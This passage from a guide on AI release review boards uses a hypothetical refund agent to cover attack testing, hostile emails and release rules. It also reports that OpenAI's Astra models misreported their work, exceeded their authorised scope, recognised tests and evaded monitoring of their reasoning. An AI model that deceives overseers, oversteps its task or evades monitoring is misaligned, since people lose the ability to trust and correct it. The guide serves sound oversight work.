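| Exact build | Versions or checksums for the model, system prompt, tools, memory settings, permissions and filters | Approving a build that nobody tested |
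| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they can write and what they know | Assuming that the tests covered a dishonest employee |
| Coverage | The tools, rules and code checks that the tests reached, and those they missed | Taking an untested rule for one that the agent obeys |
| Attack budget | The number of techniques, attempts and adaptive campaigns, and the attackers' skill | Taking a short search for proof of resistance |
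| Distinct failures | Failures grouped by missing check and by technique, with a trace for each group | Treating 40 versions of one email as 40 problems |
| Utility under attack | The share of legitimate tasks completed with and without an attack | Approving an agent that is safe because it does very little |
| Open findings | Each unrepaired failure, its severity, the largest possible loss and the person responsible | Learning about the failure from a customer |
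| Staging and production | Every tool, service or permission that differs between them | Relying on a protection that exists only in staging |

A raw count of findings can mislead in either direction. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It classified 28.0% of those cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and could not reproduce another 4.5%. A trained test team should do better than the public, but a board told of "60 findings" should still ask how many have been confirmed.

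The file should also explain the oracle and how the testers checked it, because Microsoft researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming measures and language-model judges.

The board should also ask how soon the shop would notice a theft. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a central audit log. A second logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million log entries, and it found no evidence of harm to customers. In July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about its models' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. If the refund agent's traces are complete in staging but production keeps only the replies, the board should treat that as an open finding.

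Even a complete file understates what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single attempt to measure a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The same reasoning applies to attacks, so the board should plan for outcomes at least as bad as the worst one the testers produced.

### A one-page decision for the refund agent

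The following decision uses invented results for a build with the original four tools.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Build | Refund agent 1.4, checksums attached |
| Request | Answer customer emails and refund up to 200 dollars per order without approval |
| Attacker tested | A stranger who can send any number of emails and has read the refund policy |
| Attack budget | 300 fixed emails using 15 techniques, and 15 adaptive campaigns of one day each |
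| Coverage | All four tools and every written refund rule; 9 of 11 checks in the harness code |
| Distinct failures | One. In 2 of the 15 campaigns, the attacker got a refund on their own order without the required photograph of the damage |
| Ordinary work | 94 of 100 tasks completed without an attack, 88 of 100 under attack |
| Open finding | The same failure, medium severity. Largest loss: 200 dollars per order. Responsible: the lead developer |
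| Not tested | Dishonest employees, poisoned tools, emails in other languages |
| Staging and production | The staging ledger accepts any account number, while the real payment service checks it |
| **Decision** | **Restrict** |
| Conditions | An employee approves every refund after seeing the order's owner, the photograph, the amount, the destination account and other refunds on the order. The agent starts with one employee's inbox |
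| Expiry | Six months, or sooner after a listed change |
| Dissent | The support manager would allow refunds under 50 dollars without approval |

Approval without restrictions would be hard to justify here. Two of the 15 campaigns succeeded, so the success rate among similar attackers could be as high as about 36% (95% upper bound). Each loss is small, but a method that works could spread among customers. If the shop pays 60 refunds a day and each check takes two minutes, the restriction adds two hours of work a day. The board can compare that with the likely losses and relax the restriction once the developers make `issue_refund` require a photograph.

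Refusing a release makes sense when no restriction would work reliably. If the restriction is human approval, testers can check it by mixing ten fraudulent refunds into a staging queue and counting how many the employees reject. If the employees approve most of them, human approval offers little protection, and the board should refuse the build. It should also refuse if the agent can reach the payment service without the approval step, or if the build in the file isn't the one the developers plan to release.

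The wording of the approval condition also matters. Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes content, unless the user's first instructions already gave permission. If the shop copied that exception, "Deal with the new message" might count as permission to pay a refund. The employee should approve a specific amount, order and account. Microsoft also released Cowork in phases, with early access in late March 2026 and general release in June. This gave it time to find problems while Cowork had fewer users.

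A release decision should state the conditions under which it would no longer apply. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For models under the EU's rules, reassessment may follow events such as further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new use or connection that raises the risk, or a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

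For the refund agent, these changes would force a new review:

- a different model, including an update that the provider makes under the same name
- a new tool, such as `track_parcel`, or a new kind of data for the agent to read
- a higher refund limit or a weaker approval step
- a chat window that makes customers the agent's direct users
- a change in what the agent remembers between customers
- a real loss, or a new attack that works on the released build

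Fixing a typo in the system prompt also creates a new build, but if four people had to meet for every such fix, reviews would soon become a formality. For changes that small, the regression suite and one board member's signature should be enough, as long as the developers don't decide by themselves which changes are small.

### Four release rules and how they fail

The board should choose its rule for refusing a release before it sees the results. Each of the common rules has a weakness that a determined team could exploit, and each can also mislead an honest team.

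| Rule | How a team could game it | How it can fail anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No open severe finding | Lower the severity, or close the finding after one failed replay | A team that hardly tested has no findings |
| Maximum attack success rate | Add hundreds of weak attacks | A low average can include one ruinous failure |
| No worse than the previous build | Compare only on favourable tests | Small losses add up over several releases |
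| Reasoned safety case | Leave out awkward evidence | The board may accept a persuasive argument that it cannot check |

The first rule is easy to understand and apply, but it gives the people who rate findings a great deal of power over the outcome. Microsoft's rule for frontier models, in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, depends on a similar rating, but of a model's dangerous capabilities rather than its defects. Models with low or medium risk may be released with appropriate safeguards, while those with high or critical risk need further review and mitigation first. Under both rules, someone other than the developers should assign the rating.

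A maximum attack success rate is meaningful only if the board also fixes the collection of attacks and sets separate limits for the worst outcomes. Suppose the limit is 2% and the refund agent fails 10 of 200 tests, which is 5%. If the testers add 800 old emails that no longer work on any current model, the rate falls to 1% and the same agent passes. A limit of zero doesn't solve this, because it would reward teams for weak testing. It would also have ruled out all 13 models in the concealment contest, which CAISI helped to analyse.

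The third rule protects against obvious steps backwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression tests that check whether the model resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But tests often can't detect small changes. If three attacks in 300 worked on the old build and four work on the new one, the difference could easily be chance. Yet if the true rate rose by 30% with every release, it would go from 1% to 3.7% in five releases, possibly without any single comparison looking alarming. The shop can reduce this risk by also comparing each build with a fixed older one.

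A safety case presents an argument instead of a score. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The main claim in the refund agent's case might be that a hostile email can cost the shop at most 200 dollars before an employee sees it. The argument would rest on the limit in the payment code, the approval step and the tests of both. The case should also include what would prove the claim wrong, such as a way to split one refund into several.

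This approach can handle evidence that fits no threshold, but it depends heavily on the reader. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. The refund agent is an easier subject because code limits what it can do with money. Even so, one board member should have access to the traces and the job of arguing against the case.

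The best rule for the shop is probably a combination. The first three can be minimum conditions, each with a fixed set of tests, and a short safety case can cover what the test results don't. A good argument shouldn't be enough to pass a build that misses a minimum.

### How OpenAI decided on three Astra models

OpenAI made a different decision on each of three models in autumn 2026. It restricted GPT-6 Astra because of concerns about hacking. Fortune quotes a spokesperson saying the release had already been delayed some weeks, partly because the company took extra time to make sure it was safe.

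On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reports its work.

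OpenAI's cancellation of the launch is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release at a commercially awkward time. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference. But outsiders can't judge whether the bar was in the right place. The article reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Rai attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole, so we also learn little about the Safety Advisory Group's influence.

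Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That model hadn't improved on every measure either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals in response.

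A strict "no worse than the previous build" rule would have blocked GPT-6.2 as well as GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently considers which behaviour got worse and by how much. That is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of people who want to release a product. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A rewrite may well improve a rule, but a board should record which version it applied so that nobody can later change the rule to fit the decision.

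All three decisions concerned frontier models that many kinds of customers would use. OpenAI could train another version, while the shop can only choose a different model, restrict its agent or wait. The faults in GPT-6.1 would still matter a great deal to the shop. An agent that exceeds its authority might split a refund to stay under the limit, and one that misreports its work would make human approval less reliable.

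OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's safeguards among research, internal use and external release. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. The shop could likewise require a smaller review before its employees try the agent on real orders.

### What official sources require or advise

In the United States, the advice most relevant to agents is voluntary. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that both Microsoft and OpenAI draw on. CAISI's standards work on agents has so far concentrated on improving how hijacking is measured, including research with Microsoft on detecting techniques that compromise agents' work. CAISI suggests that comparing models can help customers choose one. It also advises updating security evaluations as attackers adapt, and a board following that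 advice would ask for a search for new attacks as well as a replay of old ones.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against measures chosen in advance. The systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to manipulation by outsiders. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that issues refunds for lamps probably falls into neither group.

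Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including adversarial testing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public response to these rules and to California's law on frontier AI. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so it offers little assurance about smaller harms such as stolen refunds.

Illinois SB 315 concerns audits, which could make the public less dependent on what developers report about themselves. The shop might learn from an audit of a model's developer whether that company followed its own procedures, but not whether `issue_refund` compares the order's owner with the sender of the email.

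### Whether review boards improve outcomes

No published study seems to have measured whether agents that go through a review board cause less harm than similar agents that don't. Such a study would be difficult because companies with boards probably also test more and hire more security staff, so a simple comparison couldn't isolate the board's effect. Also, when a board refuses a build, nobody finds out what the build would have done, and the same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved.

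Published figures mostly measure activity. Microsoft's reviewers handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in a year, not counting Sensitive Use cases, but that many reviews could reflect either careful work or routine approval. It would be more informative to know how often reviews changed a product and how often serious failures appeared after approval.

To test its board, the shop could have an outsider plant a known fault in the evidence file before some meetings, such as a checksum that doesn't match the build or a success rate padded with obsolete attacks. The outsider would reveal the fault before any release goes ahead. After ten such files, the shop would have a rough idea of how often its board notices a serious problem in the evidence, but it wouldn't know how many losses the board had prevented.
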